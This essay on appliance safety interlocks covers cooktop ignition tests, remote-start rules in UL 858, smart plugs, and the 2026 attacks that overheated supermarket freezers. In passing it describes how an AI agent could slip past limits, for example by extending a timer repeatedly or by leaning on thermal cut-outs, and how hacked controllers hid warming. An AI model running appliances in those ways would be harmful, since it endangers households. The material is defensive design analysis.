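Since April 2019, new electric coil elements certified to UL 858 have had to pass a cooking oil ignition test. According to the testing company Intertek, a revision dated 18 June 2015 added the test because of unattended cooking. The appliance manufacturers' trade association had proposed it. In *Comments on November 21, 2014 Preliminary Review Topic*, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) strongly supported the proposal as a way to make food less likely to overheat and ignite.

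At first, an element passed if the oil didn't ignite. NIST's *Investigation of Residential Cooktop Ignition Prevention Technologies* describes a second option, added in a later revision. The laboratory puts a dry cast-iron pan on the element and runs the element at its highest setting for 30 minutes. The element passes if the pan's average temperature doesn't exceed 385 °C. An August 2023 revision extended the oil ignition test to most induction elements of 350 W or more, effective August 2026, according to Intertek. The test's new title mentions only coil and induction units, not the radiant elements under many ceramic-glass cooktops.

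A limit of 385 °C makes sense for oil, but paper chars and most plastics melt well below it. An element could pass the test and still set fire to a cardboard box. The sensor in Hanks and Gorbett's tests did better, although their result for the medium setting doesn't show what would happen at full power. A manufacturer could choose a much lower limit, but one low enough to avoid burning a tea towel would make the hob useless for searing meat. A temperature limit alone therefore can't make an unattended hob safe, and somebody also has to see what is on it.

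### Accidental starts

Three US recalls give some idea of what happens when a range is turned on by accident. In each, a person or pet could turn a front-mounted knob by bumping into it. The figures come from CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024), its *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2025) and its 2026 notice on Insignia gas ranges.

| Ranges | Units | Reports of accidental starts | Fires | Injuries | Free remedy |
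|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung electric, August 2024 (recall 24-335) | 1,120,905 | over 300 | about 250 | about 40, eight needing medical attention | knob locks or covers |
| LG electric, February 2025 (recall 25-126) | about 500,000 | at least 86 | more than 28 | at least 8, all minor | label with a reminder to use the control lock |
| Insignia gas, 2026 | about 3,820, plus 700 in Canada | 1 | none mentioned | none | knob covers |

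At least 18 of the Samsung fires caused extensive property damage, and pets died in seven. Five of the LG fires caused a total of more than $340,000 in damage.

These numbers show how harmful an unintended start can be, but not how often software causes one, because people and pets bumping the knobs caused these starts. They also don't show how likely an unintended start is to lead to a fire. About five in six of the Samsung reports involved a fire, compared with about one in three for LG, but people are far more likely to report a fire than a warm burner they noticed and turned off. Remote starts may be more dangerous, because a network command can start a range in an empty house, whereas a person who bumps a knob is at least in the kitchen at that moment.

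A cover or lock on the knob always makes an accidental turn harder, but LG's label works only if the owner remembers to switch on the control lock after cooking. CPSC also advises owners never to leave anything on top of a range. Owners of Samsung's Wi-Fi models can turn on a phone alert for when a burner comes on, but it helps only if they can then get to the range or switch it off remotely.

Electrical faults can start a heating element too. In November 2024, Wolf recalled about 44,000 ranges because spilled liquid could cause a short circuit and turn on the griddle, according to NTD's *Half a Million Electric Ranges Recalled Due to Fire Hazard*. UL 858 covers one such fault. Since July 2016, it has required that a single failure in a switch or relay not leave a surface element on when its control is off, according to Intertek's *SUN*. A manufacturer can meet this requirement by adding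 a second set of contacts, so that the element still turns off if one relay welds shut.

### The June ovens

In 2019, three owners of June countertop ovens, which could be started from a phone app, reported that their ovens had preheated on their own. Techdirt's *Rogue 'Smart' Ovens Again Highlight How Dumb Tech Is Often The Smarter* quotes an account of the first overnight case, in May. The owner had roasted potatoes at about 5 pm and left them in the oven to cool. The oven came on at 1.20 am and ran at 425 °F (218 °C) for four hours and 32 minutes, burning the potatoes. Mic's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night* reports that another owner woke to a phone notification that her oven had finished preheating to 400 °F (204 °C).

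June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, blamed accidental taps and unintended Alexa commands rather than the company's software, according to Engadget's *June promises to fix smart ovens that are preheating accidentally* (2019). Three accounts are too few to establish the cause or estimate how often this happens. The cause hardly matters for the oven's design, because a slipped finger, a bug in the app and an AI agent can all send the same valid preheat command.

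The Spoon's *June to release software update to prevent accidental oven preheating* describes the two-stage fix the company announced. From September, owners would be able to turn remote preheating off, but it would stay on by default. Early in 2020, another update would let the oven check for food with its camera and door sensor, and turn off the heat after a set time if it found none. As announced, the second update would not have turned off the oven with the potatoes in it, because it would switch off only empty ovens, which are less dangerous than ovens with food inside.

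### Remote starting under UL 858

UL 858 has had a supplement on "smart enabled" ranges since its 2014 edition. The supplement sorts cooking modes by whether a person normally stays with them. Hobs and open-door grills count as attended, and manufacturers may not offer remote operation for them. Baking, steaming and closed-door grilling count as unattended, and users may operate them remotely after local enabling, the physical step at the appliance described earlier.

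The rules on how long local enabling lasts used to be much stricter. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) describes a November 2017 revision that replaced two older methods. In one, the user could program the oven remotely, but the oven cancelled the program unless somebody pressed its start button within 10 minutes. In the other, somebody set the oven to remote mode with the door closed, and opening the door before cooking began cancelled that mode.

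The door rule was a clever piece of design, because it tied permission to what was inside. A person who closed the door and pressed the button had just had a chance to look in, and nobody could add a tray or a box afterwards without cancelling the remote mode. It would probably have stopped an oven from reheating a forgotten tray of potatoes, since the cook had opened the door to put them in. (June's oven was a countertop model. These come under a different standard, UL 1026, which also addresses remote control by phone, according to UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*.)

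Under the 2017 revision, which took effect in September 2020, a user has to enable remote operation at the oven only once. After that, the user can start it remotely any number of times, even if people open the door or cook by hand in between. Manufacturers may make opening the door cancel remote mode. Those that don't must warn owners in the instructions not to keep anything flammable or easily damaged by heat in the oven, on top of it or close to the hob's elements. In a Fisher & Paykel manual on Manuals.online, a version of the warning appears between advice on hot surfaces and advice on aluminium foil, where a household that stores baking trays in its oven could easily miss it.

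A revision of April 2022 made an exception to the ban on remote hobs. It covers induction hobs with closed-loop cooking, in which a sensor measures the temperature and the hob adjusts its power to match a target. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023) lists the conditions:

- Somebody must enable remote operation at the hob and start each element there by hand, in two steps.
- The hob must refuse remote operation of any element whose own control is off.
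- The user may change the cooking remotely, but the target may not exceed 316 °C.
- The hob must display the active target, or indicate that someone is operating it remotely.

If the sensor is a separate device, the laboratory also sets the target to maximum with the sensor away from the element. The system must detect the missing feedback and shut the element down within two minutes. This test is also useful for AI agents, because an agent that reads "20 °C" from a sensor lying on the worktop would have reason to keep requesting more heat.

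UL 858 also prohibits a smart control from disabling a protective function or changing how it responds. Another rule in Intertek's 2018 notice prohibits control sequences that make a protective control act where an ordinary control normally would. An agent would break this rule if it ran an oven at full power and left the thermal cut-out to regulate the temperature. The rule keeps down the demand rate in the earlier arithmetic.

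These limits may still be changeable over the network, however. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2025), an April 2025 revision added conditions for remote updates to class B software (a backup temperature limit, for example). All heating must be off during the update, and the safety functions must still work afterwards. The user must authorise updates, but can authorise all of them in advance when registering the range or downloading the app. Certified ranges must comply by August 2028. A range can therefore meet UL 858 with its hob limits in firmware that the manufacturer can replace remotely, and such limits are not hard interlocks.

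IEC's 2024 cooker standard takes a similar direction, adding requirements for the remote operation of ovens and for remotely adjusted induction hobs. Under one of its notes, changing a target remotely doesn't count as remote operation if the user has to confirm the change by hand at the hob. An agent could therefore work out a temperature for a sauce and send it to the hob, where the cook would accept it with one press.

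In Europe, these rules are still a draft standard, which CENELEC opened for comment until February 2026, with publication planned for April 2027. The draft proposes giving countries up to three years after publication to withdraw conflicting standards, so manufacturers may be able to use the older rules until about 2030.

### Locks on self-cleaning ovens

A pyrolytic oven cleans itself by heating to more than 350 °C. Opening the door at that temperature could burn someone, and the fresh air could make smouldering grease flare up. The oven therefore bolts the door, and a switch must confirm that the bolt is in place before the oven can heat that far. The bolt should stay in place until the oven has cooled, even if someone cancels the cycle or the power fails.

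The lock keeps people away from the heat, but a plastic tray could still be inside the oven. UL 858 therefore requires a person to select both the cleaning mode and the remote mode at the oven before anyone can start the cycle remotely. The door must lock as soon as the person selects cleaning. This works better than the old door rule for baking, which has the same purpose, because nobody can put anything in the oven between the last look and the start.

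The thermal cut-out in a self-cleaning oven has to be set above the cleaning temperature, so it is a loose limit for ordinary cooking. A manufacturer could tighten the limit by adding a second cut-out, set at about 300 °C, to the heating circuit. Sliding the door bolt shut would close a switch that bypasses the second cut-out, leaving only the first. If a person moves the bolt with a lever, no command can produce cleaning heat. If a motor moves it, the oven's main program can lock the door and raise the limit by itself, so the motor would need its own protected circuit.

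### Space heaters on smart plugs

The rules above apply to appliances designed to work remotely. A smart plug, which switches a wall socket on and off by network command, can add remote control to an appliance whose manufacturer never considered it. If someone leaves a fan heater's mechanical switch on and plugs the heater into a smart plug, an agent can start the heater from anywhere.

A command to the plug in effect operates the heater remotely. But the heater has no remote mode and no local enabling, and the laboratory that tested it may have had no reason to check what happens if it starts in an empty room. The heater and the plug could each meet their own standard, because the hazard appears only when someone uses them together.

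The heater's own cut-out still works, but it responds to heat inside the casing, so it may not trip if a duvet slides to the floor in front of the heater. Switching the plug off and on can also reset some cut-outs, as described earlier. A heater draws close to the maximum current of many smart plugs, and if the plug's relay contacts weld together, an "off" command won't turn the heater off.

An agent may turn on a heater by mistake. It identifies a plug by the name that someone typed into an app, and the plug called "living room lamp" in June may have a heater plugged into it by December. Many smart plugs measure power, so a plug could cut off any load above, say, 500 W unless somebody had pressed its button. An attacker might remove the limit because it is in firmware, but it would still prevent this kind of mistake.

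The heater itself can provide better protection. Many heaters with electronic controls go into standby when the power returns and stay there until someone presses a button, which amounts to local enabling at no extra cost. Requiring this of all portable heaters would prevent a smart plug from starting them. It would also prevent heaters that protect pipes from frost from restarting after a power cut, so those would need an exception, preferably with a low maximum power.

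### What each action needs

No network command should be able to start a hob. On a hob with knobs, the knob's contacts can be wired in series with the element, so that turning the knob off breaks the circuit whatever the software does. A touch-control hob has no such contacts and needs a separate protected chip to register the touch. Owners lose very little, because somebody has to put the pan on the hob anyway and can turn it on then.

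Starting an oven remotely is reasonable if someone has recently looked inside. Local enabling, by pressing a button on the oven, should lapse when the door opens, as it did before 2017, and also after a fixed time such as 12 hours. This doesn't need software. Pressing the button can close a relay that holds itself closed through a switch in the door, so opening the door releases it. The user would have to press the button once for each remotely started meal, an inconvenience that the 2017 revision removed. The design also assumes that a person presses the button, so a device that presses buttons on command would defeat it.

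**Raising a setpoint** needs different safeguards in an oven and on a hob. A firmware limit is probably enough for an oven's ordinary cooking temperatures, provided somebody has enabled the oven and nobody has opened the door since. Cleaning temperatures should remain available only when the door is bolted. On an induction hob, a remote increase could heat a pan of oil towards ignition, so the 316 °C maximum and the check for a misplaced sensor should be in a part that a remote update cannot change.

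**Extending a timer** by half an hour every half hour lets an agent keep an oven on all night, though each extension looks harmless. The device should limit the total running time since somebody last touched it, and remote commands should not be able to restart the count. A twelve-hour limit would still allow a slow roast. The timer that ends local enabling could enforce this limit if it also cut the heat when it ran out.

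**Switching off** should always work remotely, since a mistake usually means only an undercooked dinner. UL 858 has allowed it for hobs since the 2022 revision, provided the hob confirms that it received and carried out the command. The hob should confirm this by measuring the current through the element, because a control board with a welded relay can report "off" while the hob is still heating. After a remote "off", a self-cleaning oven should keep its door locked and its cooling fan running until the temperature has fallen.

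## The 2026 attacks on supermarket refrigeration

In October and November 2026, attackers remotely warmed freezers and cold rooms across Europe. In one night, controllers at hundreds of sites carried out the attackers' commands as they would a technician's. Many of the commands used defrosting, an ordinary function. The equipment was commercial, but the same thing could happen in a kitchen. A household frost-free refrigerator has the same kind of defrost heater, and IEC exempts refrigerators from its local-enabling rule.

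### France in October, a dozen countries in November

The first attacks hit France overnight on Sunday 11 October. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers remotely triggered the defrost function and that fresh food spoiled. Many of the controllers came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reports that others came from Dixell, an Italian brand owned by the US company Copeland. At a supermarket near Bordeaux, attackers reportedly changed freezer settings from −22 °C to 150 °C. A technician saw several settings change every second, which suggests a script. None of these reports attributes the commands to an AI agent, but a limit inside the freezer would work the same way against a script or an AI agent.

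Published counts of the French stores vary, partly because they cover different chains. The Developpez.com article *Des cybercriminels ont dégelé les congélateurs de centaines de supermarchés* reports that up to 200 Intermarché stores were affected and that the systems blew air at 50 °C. Martin cites a broadcaster's figures of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. Those figures omit E. Leclerc, another large chain that confirmed an attack. *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack* (Everitt, 2026) estimates around 500 stores from reported incidents, and another Developpez.com article, *Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs, à l'origine d'incendies*, gives 700. The total was probably between 400 and 700.

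A second wave followed on the night of 1 to 2 November. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* reports that it hit around a dozen countries. *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) names nine and reports that nobody had claimed responsibility. The victims included 15 Carrefour stores in Belgium, 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland and at least 17 businesses in the Netherlands, according to Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026). A butcher near Antwerp estimated a loss of €15,000 in meat.

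On the same night, attackers changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service, the Établissement français du sang (EFS). Pujol (2026), in *Après les supermarchés, les pirates des frigos s'attaquent aux réserves de sang*, writes that the setpoint, or target temperature, went from −30 °C to 110 °C. Poireault (2026), in *France Blood Service Hack Sends Blood Storage Temperatures to 110°C*, writes that some rooms actually reached 110 °C. This is far less plausible, because plasma would not have survived at that temperature and the EFS lost no blood products (EFS, 2026). Alarms alerted staff in time to bring some cold rooms under control and move the plasma out of others.

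The attackers could work remotely because many controllers were reachable from the internet and ran old software. Danfoss told Everitt that most of the affected units were discontinued models or had outdated firmware. It had phased out one model in 2016 and declared another end-of-life in 2021, and neither still receives security updates. Its current model received a fix for several known flaws in August 2025, according to Cooling Post's *Keeping systems safe from cyber attacks*, but the fix protects only units on which it has been installed.

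### How a defrost should end

Each time someone opens a freezer, damp air enters and its moisture settles as frost on the evaporator, the cold coil that takes heat out of the compartment. Thick frost blocks the airflow, so the controller has to melt it every few hours. The usual sequence with an electric heater is as follows:

1. The controller stops the compressor and switches on a heater next to the evaporator. A schedule, a switch or a network command can start this step, according to Danfoss' *AK-CT 550A User Guide* (2016).
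2. The frost melts. A sensor on the evaporator stays close to 0 °C during this time, because most of the heat goes into melting ice.
3. Once the ice has gone, the evaporator warms quickly. The controller switches the heater off when the sensor reaches a set end temperature.
4. If the sensor never reaches that temperature, perhaps because it has come loose, the controller ends the defrost after a maximum time. Danfoss calls this setting a "safety time".
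5. The meltwater drips away for a few minutes, a stage that Emerson's *XR40CX* manual calls dripping time, and then cooling resumes.

In the manual for its XR60CX controller, Dixell lists a default end temperature of 8 °C and a default maximum time of 15 or 30 minutes, depending on the version.

The end temperature matters because the evaporator heats quickly once the frost is gone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a home freezer has a 200 W heater and half a kilogram of frost at −20 °C. Warming the frost to 0 °C takes about 21 kJ and melting it takes another 167 kJ, so the heater needs a little under 16 minutes. After that, the 200 W heats the bare evaporator. If the evaporator is 1 kg of aluminium, which takes 0.9 kJ to warm by 1 °C, its temperature rises by about 13 °C a minute, less whatever heat the air carries away. It could pass 60 °C within five minutes of the last ice melting.

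The end temperature and the maximum time are settings in the controller, so an attacker who controls it can change both. The XR60CX accepts an end temperature of up to 50 °C and a maximum time of up to 255 minutes. A technician may have good reason to use such values on an unusual installation, but limits this high give little protection against someone who wants to overheat a freezer.

Home refrigerators commonly have a bimetal thermostat clipped to the evaporator and wired in series with the defrost heater. It opens at, say, 10 °C, whatever the controller does, and closes again only when the evaporator is well below freezing. This makes it more useful than an ordinary self-resetting cut-out, because if an attacker keeps the compressor off, the evaporator never gets that cold again and the heater stays off after one defrost.

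Many refrigerators also have a thermal fuse, which melts at perhaps 70 °C and permanently breaks the heater circuit. It protects against a bimetal thermostat whose contacts have stuck closed. Once the fuse melts, the refrigerator still cools but cannot defrost, so frost builds up over the following weeks until somebody calls a technician. This is an acceptable safe state for the heater. The fuse also matters in refrigerators that use isobutane, a flammable refrigerant, because a red-hot heater could ignite a leak.

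### Settings that a fixed range would have refused

According to Emerson's *XR06CX* manual, the controller starts the compressor when the temperature rises a certain amount above the setpoint. With a setpoint of 110 °C, the compressor stays off and the freezer slowly warms to the temperature of its surroundings. It would get hotter than that only with a source of heat, such as the defrost heater. In the blood service's cold rooms, according to EFS, both the temperature and the defrost thresholds showed very high values. Together, these settings could stop the cooling and prolong the heating.

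A device with a permitted range rejects any setting below a minimum or above a maximum. Danfoss' *AK-CC 550* (2010) manual includes such ranges in its presets. One preset for a freezer cabinet has a setpoint of −28 °C and allows −30 °C to −22 °C. Another for a freezer room has a setpoint of −22 °C and allows −24 °C to −20 °C. The table applies a similar but invented range of −35 °C to −18 °C to the changes reported in 2026, and an invented maximum of 15 °C to the defrost end temperature.

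| Reported change | Where | With the fixed range |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint from −30 °C to 110 °C | French blood service | refused |
| Setting from −22 °C to 150 °C | supermarket near Bordeaux | refused |
| Temperature set to 50 °C | ICA store in Sweden | refused |
| Setting from −20 °C to −10 °C | frozen-food store in the Netherlands | refused |
| Defrost threshold raised to a very high temperature | French blood service | refused |
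| Start a defrost | French supermarkets | accepted |

The Dutch case is the hardest of the refused changes to catch. Food at −10 °C still looks frozen, and a range wide enough for every kind of freezer might well include that temperature. Frozen food generally needs −18 °C or colder for long storage, so the change would have shortened its life. According to Move the Needle, Danfoss said it intervened quickly.

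The command to start a defrost would pass any range check, because it contains no temperature and every freezer has to defrost several times a day. A temperature range can limit how hot the evaporator gets during a defrost, but not how many defrosts an attacker starts.

An attacker also must not be able to change the range. In Danfoss's presets, the minimum and maximum are settings too, so someone with enough access may be able to widen the range and then choose a value inside it. Controllers need this flexibility because manufacturers sell one model for many jobs. One setpoint on Dixell's XR60CX can go from −55 °C to 150 °C. The value reported near Bordeaux matches the top of that range, and the 50 °C reported in Sweden matches the highest defrost end temperature the model accepts. This may be coincidence, since the reports do not name the model, but a script that writes the largest number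 each setting allows would produce the same values.

A home refrigerator serves one purpose, so its manufacturer can set a narrow temperature range at the factory and store it in memory that no update can rewrite. The range might be −24 °C to −18 °C for the freezer and 2 °C to 8 °C for the fresh-food compartment. Owners would lose almost nothing. An agent could still make a poor choice within the range, such as keeping milk at 8 °C to save electricity, but the milk would sour a few days early, which is too minor a harm to need an interlock. The 2 °C limit also protects some medicines that freezing can ruin, such as insulin.

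Refrigerators also need remote commands less than other appliances do. Poireault reports that European supermarkets generally connect theirs because the law requires timestamped temperature records and an alarm for abnormal warming. The connection also lets engineers repair faults without a visit. To meet both legal requirements, a refrigerator only has to send data. If the refrigerators had sent temperatures but accepted no remote commands, the attackers could not have changed their settings, though technicians would have had to visit more often.

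### The fires

CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (2026) reports that the October attack sparked fires. Another Developpez.com article, *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, refers to "débuts d'incendie" (fires in their early stages). How many fires started and what burned are unclear. Danfoss's statement to Everitt covers old models, firmware and internet exposure, but not heaters or cut-outs. As of early December 2026, the public record does not show whether independent cut-outs at the sites with fires were missing, had failed or had been bypassed.

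Some equipment quite possibly never had a cut-out. Danfoss' *AK-CC 550* (2015) instructions make the installer responsible for fitting "the necessary safety devices". Installers assemble a supermarket's system on site from cabinets, controllers and wiring that may come from different companies, and an installer who trusts the controller's safety time could omit the cut-out. A household refrigerator, by contrast, leaves the factory complete, and a laboratory tests its heater and cut-out together.

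A bimetal thermostat that opens at 10 °C would have switched the heater off long before a freezer got to 50 °C. If freezers in Stockholm really reached 50 °C, as the store's sales manager said, then they had no such thermostat, it didn't work, or the heat came from elsewhere. Some systems, for example, defrost with hot refrigerant gas, which a cut-out in an electric circuit would not stop. Coker describes 50 °C as the setting at an ICA store, not as a measurement, so even this evidence is weak.

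Fires would not prove that cut-outs were missing, either, because when many devices are commanded at once, a few failed cut-outs are enough for fires to start. Suppose 500 stores each had 40 electrically heated cabinets and, as in the earlier oven example, 1% of the cut-outs had failed unnoticed. Then 200 of the 20,000 heaters would have had no working cut-out that night.

The fault may also have been outside the cabinets. Danfoss controllers can stagger defrosts so that several cabinets don't start at once. If an electrician sized the supply for only a few heaters running at a time, a command to start them all could overload it. Circuit breakers, which are also hard interlocks, should then trip, but a loose connection can overheat at a current too low to trip them. Investigators would need to establish which part caught fire before anyone could say what protection was missing.

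Whatever caused the fires in France, they are a reason to check that connected home refrigerators still have their cut-outs, particularly where a manufacturer has replaced the bimetal disc with firmware.

### How long cooling may stay off

A cut-out that prevents a fire can still leave a freezer full of spoiled food. For example, if a home freezer holds 20 kg of food at −20 °C and 40 W of heat leaks in through its walls, warming the food to 0 °C takes about 800 kJ and thawing it about 5,000 kJ. With the compressor and heater both off, the food thaws completely in roughly 40 hours. With a 200 W heater running, it thaws in less than seven. By switching off the heater, the bimetal thermostat therefore gives the household another day or so to notice. It can't restart the cooling, and food at the edges will be unsafe well before the middle has thawed.

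The time limit has to apply to how long the cooling is off, whatever the reason. An attacker could stay within a maximum defrost time and still keep the cooling off all night by starting a new 30-minute defrost as soon as the last one ends. A setpoint of 110 °C would also keep it off, without any defrost.

Older frost-free refrigerators had something close to this limit without any software. A small motor turned a cam, which moved a single switch between the compressor circuit and the heater. After perhaps eight hours of cooling, the cam switched to the heater for about 25 minutes and then back to the compressor, and no command could keep it on the heater. Manufacturers replaced the motor with an electronic board that saves energy by defrosting only when necessary, but this made the limit on defrosting part of the program, much as AECL moved the Therac-25's interlocks into software.

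A modern version could use a small protected chip with its own sensor in the food compartment. If a freezer stays warmer than, say, −12 °C for two hours, the chip disconnects the heater and runs the compressor, whatever the main program commands. The chip counts time only while the compartment is too warm, because a simple timer would overcool a refrigerator in a cold garage, where the compressor may rightly stay off for hours. An agent could still pause the cooling for an hour when electricity is expensive.

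A refrigerator's safe state is cooling, whereas an oven's is off. The owner must still be able to turn the refrigerator off for cleaning or before moving house, which a switch on the appliance can provide. The compressor also needs its own protection. Cooling Post reports that an attack on an Israeli food processor reprogrammed the refrigeration controllers and destroyed the compressors. Household compressors commonly have a bimetal overload protector that cuts the power when the motor gets too hot. The backup chip must not be able to bypass this protector, even if the food spoils.

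No limit can keep food cold if the compressor has broken down, so somebody has to find out in time to move the food. The blood service saved its plasma this way because its alarms worked even after the attackers had changed the cold rooms' settings, but alarms may not always work in such an attack. Martin describes research by the security company Claroty in which a hacked Danfoss controller switched off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. An alarm that relied on the controller's readings would have stayed silent. A battery-powered thermometer in the freezer, with its own sensor and a loud buzzer, would not have depended on those readings, though someone has to be at home to hear it.

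## Water heaters, boilers and thermostats

Heating equipment has no single safe state, whereas an oven is safe when off and a refrigerator is safe when cooling. Overheated water scalds people and can burst a tank, while lukewarm water lets bacteria grow. A boiler that opens its gas valve without lighting can cause an explosion, and one that stays off in freezing weather can leave a house with burst pipes. This equipment therefore often needs both an upper and a lower limit, and strengthening one can weaken the other.

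### Three protections on one tank

A storage water heater keeps perhaps 190 litres of water hot until somebody opens a tap. Its thermostat is the control function, and an owner or agent can set it.

If the contacts in an electric water heater's thermostat weld together, the element keeps heating until a high-limit switch breaks its circuit. According to one heater's instructions on ManualsOnline, this switch opens at 190 °F (88 °C), and someone must reset it by hand after the water cools by 30 °F (17 °C). For another heater, ManualsLib's *Important Safety Information* requires a qualified technician to reset the switch and find out why the water overheated before returning the heater to service.

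In that second heater, the thermostat and the high-limit switch are parts of a single control that touches the outside of the tank. This design is cheap and compact, but it has the same weakness as two oven sensors on one bracket. If the control comes loose from the tank, the thermostat keeps the heat on and the high-limit switch trips late or not at all.

The temperature and pressure relief valve protects against this failure because its probe sits in the water and it works without electricity. It also protects against a gas heater's fuel valve sticking open. According to the Washington State Department of Health (2025), the relief valve opens at about 210 °F (99 °C) or at a preset pressure, usually 125 or 150 psi (8.6 or 10.3 bar). Hot water then escapes and cold water replaces it. The valve also relieves the pressure when water expands as it warms and has nowhere to go, although a small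 expansion tank should absorb normal expansion.

The valve opens just below 100 °C because water under pressure stays liquid well above that temperature. If a tank splits at 150 °C, almost a tenth of the water turns to steam at once. A 190-litre tank would produce about 30 cubic metres of steam, enough to fill a small bedroom. San Diego County's *Hot Water Heater T&P Valve* compares an overheated 30-gallon (114-litre) heater to a stick of dynamite.

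A 4.5 kW element takes nearly two hours to raise 190 litres from 50 °C to 88 °C, and another half hour to reach 99 °C, so neither device needs to act quickly. Mineral deposits can block a relief valve, but checking it is one of the few proof tests that a household can carry out. The City of Tavares, in Florida, tells owners to work the valve's lever at least once a year and to call a plumber if no water comes out.

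### Scalds at temperatures the cut-out permits

The high-limit switch and the relief valve protect the tank and the building, but they don't keep a child in a bath from being scalded, because water burns skin at temperatures far below 88 °C.

CPSC's *Avoiding Tap Water Scalds* gives exposure times for third-degree burns, which destroy the full thickness of the skin. Medical Xpress (2023) reports times for a "serious burn" from a study in *Injury Prevention*, and the *Technical Bulletin* from A. O. Smith, a water heater maker, gives times for permanent burns.

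| Water temperature | CPSC | Medical Xpress | A. O. Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 °C (120 °F) | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 5 minutes, at 50 °C |
| 54 °C (130 °F) | 30 seconds | 25 seconds | 25 seconds, at 55 °C |
| 60 °C (140 °F) | 6 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |

The figures differ partly because they describe different degrees of burn. The Journalist's Resource says the study's times are for a child. Children's thinner skin burns sooner, so the study's nine minutes is hard to reconcile with CPSC's five. A. O. Smith traces its table to experiments that Moritz and Henriques carried out at Harvard in the 1940s, and ISO Services' *Preventing Burns and Scalding Injuries from Tap Water* (2010) traces a similar table to the same experiments. The sources agree on how steeply the danger rises with temperature. On CPSC's figures, an increase of 11 °C cuts the time to a burn from five minutes to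 six seconds. Most people would get out of the water within five minutes, but a toddler or a frail adult may not get out within six seconds.

US manufacturers agreed in 1988 to set new water heaters to 120 °F at the factory. Tap water still causes about a quarter of the country's scald burns, according to Medical Xpress. One likely reason is that anyone can raise the setting when the shower runs cold. An AI agent can raise it too, perhaps after a guest complains, and the next person to use the tap may not know.

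### Why the tank should be hotter than the tap

Lowering the maximum tank temperature to 49 °C would prevent most scalds but make it more likely that *Legionella* bacteria grow in the tank. They multiply in water between roughly 20 and 45 °C, and a tank set to 49 °C may well be that cool near the bottom. People who breathe in fine droplets containing the bacteria, for example in a shower, can develop severe pneumonia. Health authorities therefore commonly advise storing hot water at 60 °C, which kills the bacteria. This conflicts with CPSC's advice that all users lower their heaters to 49 °C.

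A thermostatic mixing valve removes the conflict by letting the tank stay hotter than the water at the tap. It blends hot water from the tank with cold from the main. A capsule of wax sits in the blended stream, and when the blend gets too hot, the wax expands and pushes a piston that narrows the hot inlet and widens the cold one. A spring pushes the piston back as the wax cools. If the cold supply fails, a well-made valve shuts off nearly all the hot water. A plumber sets the temperature with a screw, often under a locked cap. The valve has no electrical parts, so commands can't reach it.

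This lets an agent heat the tank further when electricity is cheap and let it cool when electricity is expensive. If the cold water is at 10 °C and the valve delivers 48 °C, a 190-litre tank provides 250 litres at the tap when heated to 60 °C and about 325 litres when heated to 75 °C. People in the house would notice only that the hot water lasted longer.

A single mixing valve at the tank outlet protects every tap, but the pipes beyond it hold lukewarm water between uses, and the bacteria can grow there. Valves near the taps, the position HealthDay (2023) describes, leave only a short length of lukewarm pipe, but a house needs several of them. Scale and wear can make a valve stick. A mixing valve is easier to test than an oven's cut-out, because anyone can hold a thermometer under the tap. The *Injury Prevention* study argues that the health care costs of scalds justify considering a requirement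 to fit mixing valves to all new water heaters. The case for such a requirement is stronger for heaters that accept remote commands.

The mixing valve doesn't stop an agent from keeping the tank too cool. An agent told to save money might hold it at 40 °C for weeks, and nobody would feel anything wrong. The heater should keep its own record of when the whole tank last reached 60 °C, and reheat it to that temperature if, say, seven days pass without it getting there, whatever the agent requests. Ordinary firmware is probably good enough for this rule. An attacker could remove it, but bacteria would take days or weeks to build up, which leaves time for an alert on the heater's own display.

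### How a gas burner proves its flame

A gas boiler has temperature limits like an electric heater's, but its most urgent hazard is unburned gas. A 24 kW boiler uses about 0.6 litres of natural gas a second. If the valve stayed open for ten minutes with no flame, about 380 litres would escape, enough to make more than seven cubic metres of explosive mixture.

No command from a thermostat opens the gas valve directly. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), the international standard for burner controls, treats the thermostat's call for heat as a start signal, which releases the burner control from its start position. The control then works through a sequence of its own. In a typical boiler with a fan, the steps are these:

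1. The control checks that its flame detector reports no flame. A signal at this stage means that the detector is faulty or that gas is already burning. In the BurnerPRO, a control made by Fireye (2023), a flame signal before the start or during the purge keeps the fuel valves shut and locks the control out.
2. The fan purges the combustion chamber and flue with the gas off, to clear any unburnt mixture.
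3. The igniter comes on. Some igniters are hot surfaces that need time to warm up, 20 seconds in one Emerson furnace control.
4. The gas valve opens for the ignition trial. If no flame appears in the permitted time, the valve closes.
5. While the burner runs, the control keeps checking the flame and shuts off the gas if it goes out.

Many household boilers detect the flame with a metal rod. A flame conducts a small current better in one direction than in the other, so an alternating voltage on the rod produces a slightly one-sided current. A rod touching the casing passes current equally both ways, so the control can distinguish this fault from a flame.

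*Automatic burner control systems for burners and appliances* (iTeh Standards), a draft of the European standard EN 298, defines the flame failure response time as the time between the loss of the sensed flame and the removal of power from the gas valve's terminals. The valve needs power to stay open, so a power outage also closes it.

IEC leaves the timings to the standards for each kind of appliance. For gas burners with fans, European rules generally allow a few seconds for the flame to appear and about one second to cut power to the valve after the flame goes out. In the 24 kW boiler, a failed ignition lasting five seconds releases about three litres of gas. If the fan's air mixed perfectly with the contents of the chamber, one change of air would remove 63% of that gas and four would remove 98%, so a purge that ends early can leave a good deal of it behind.

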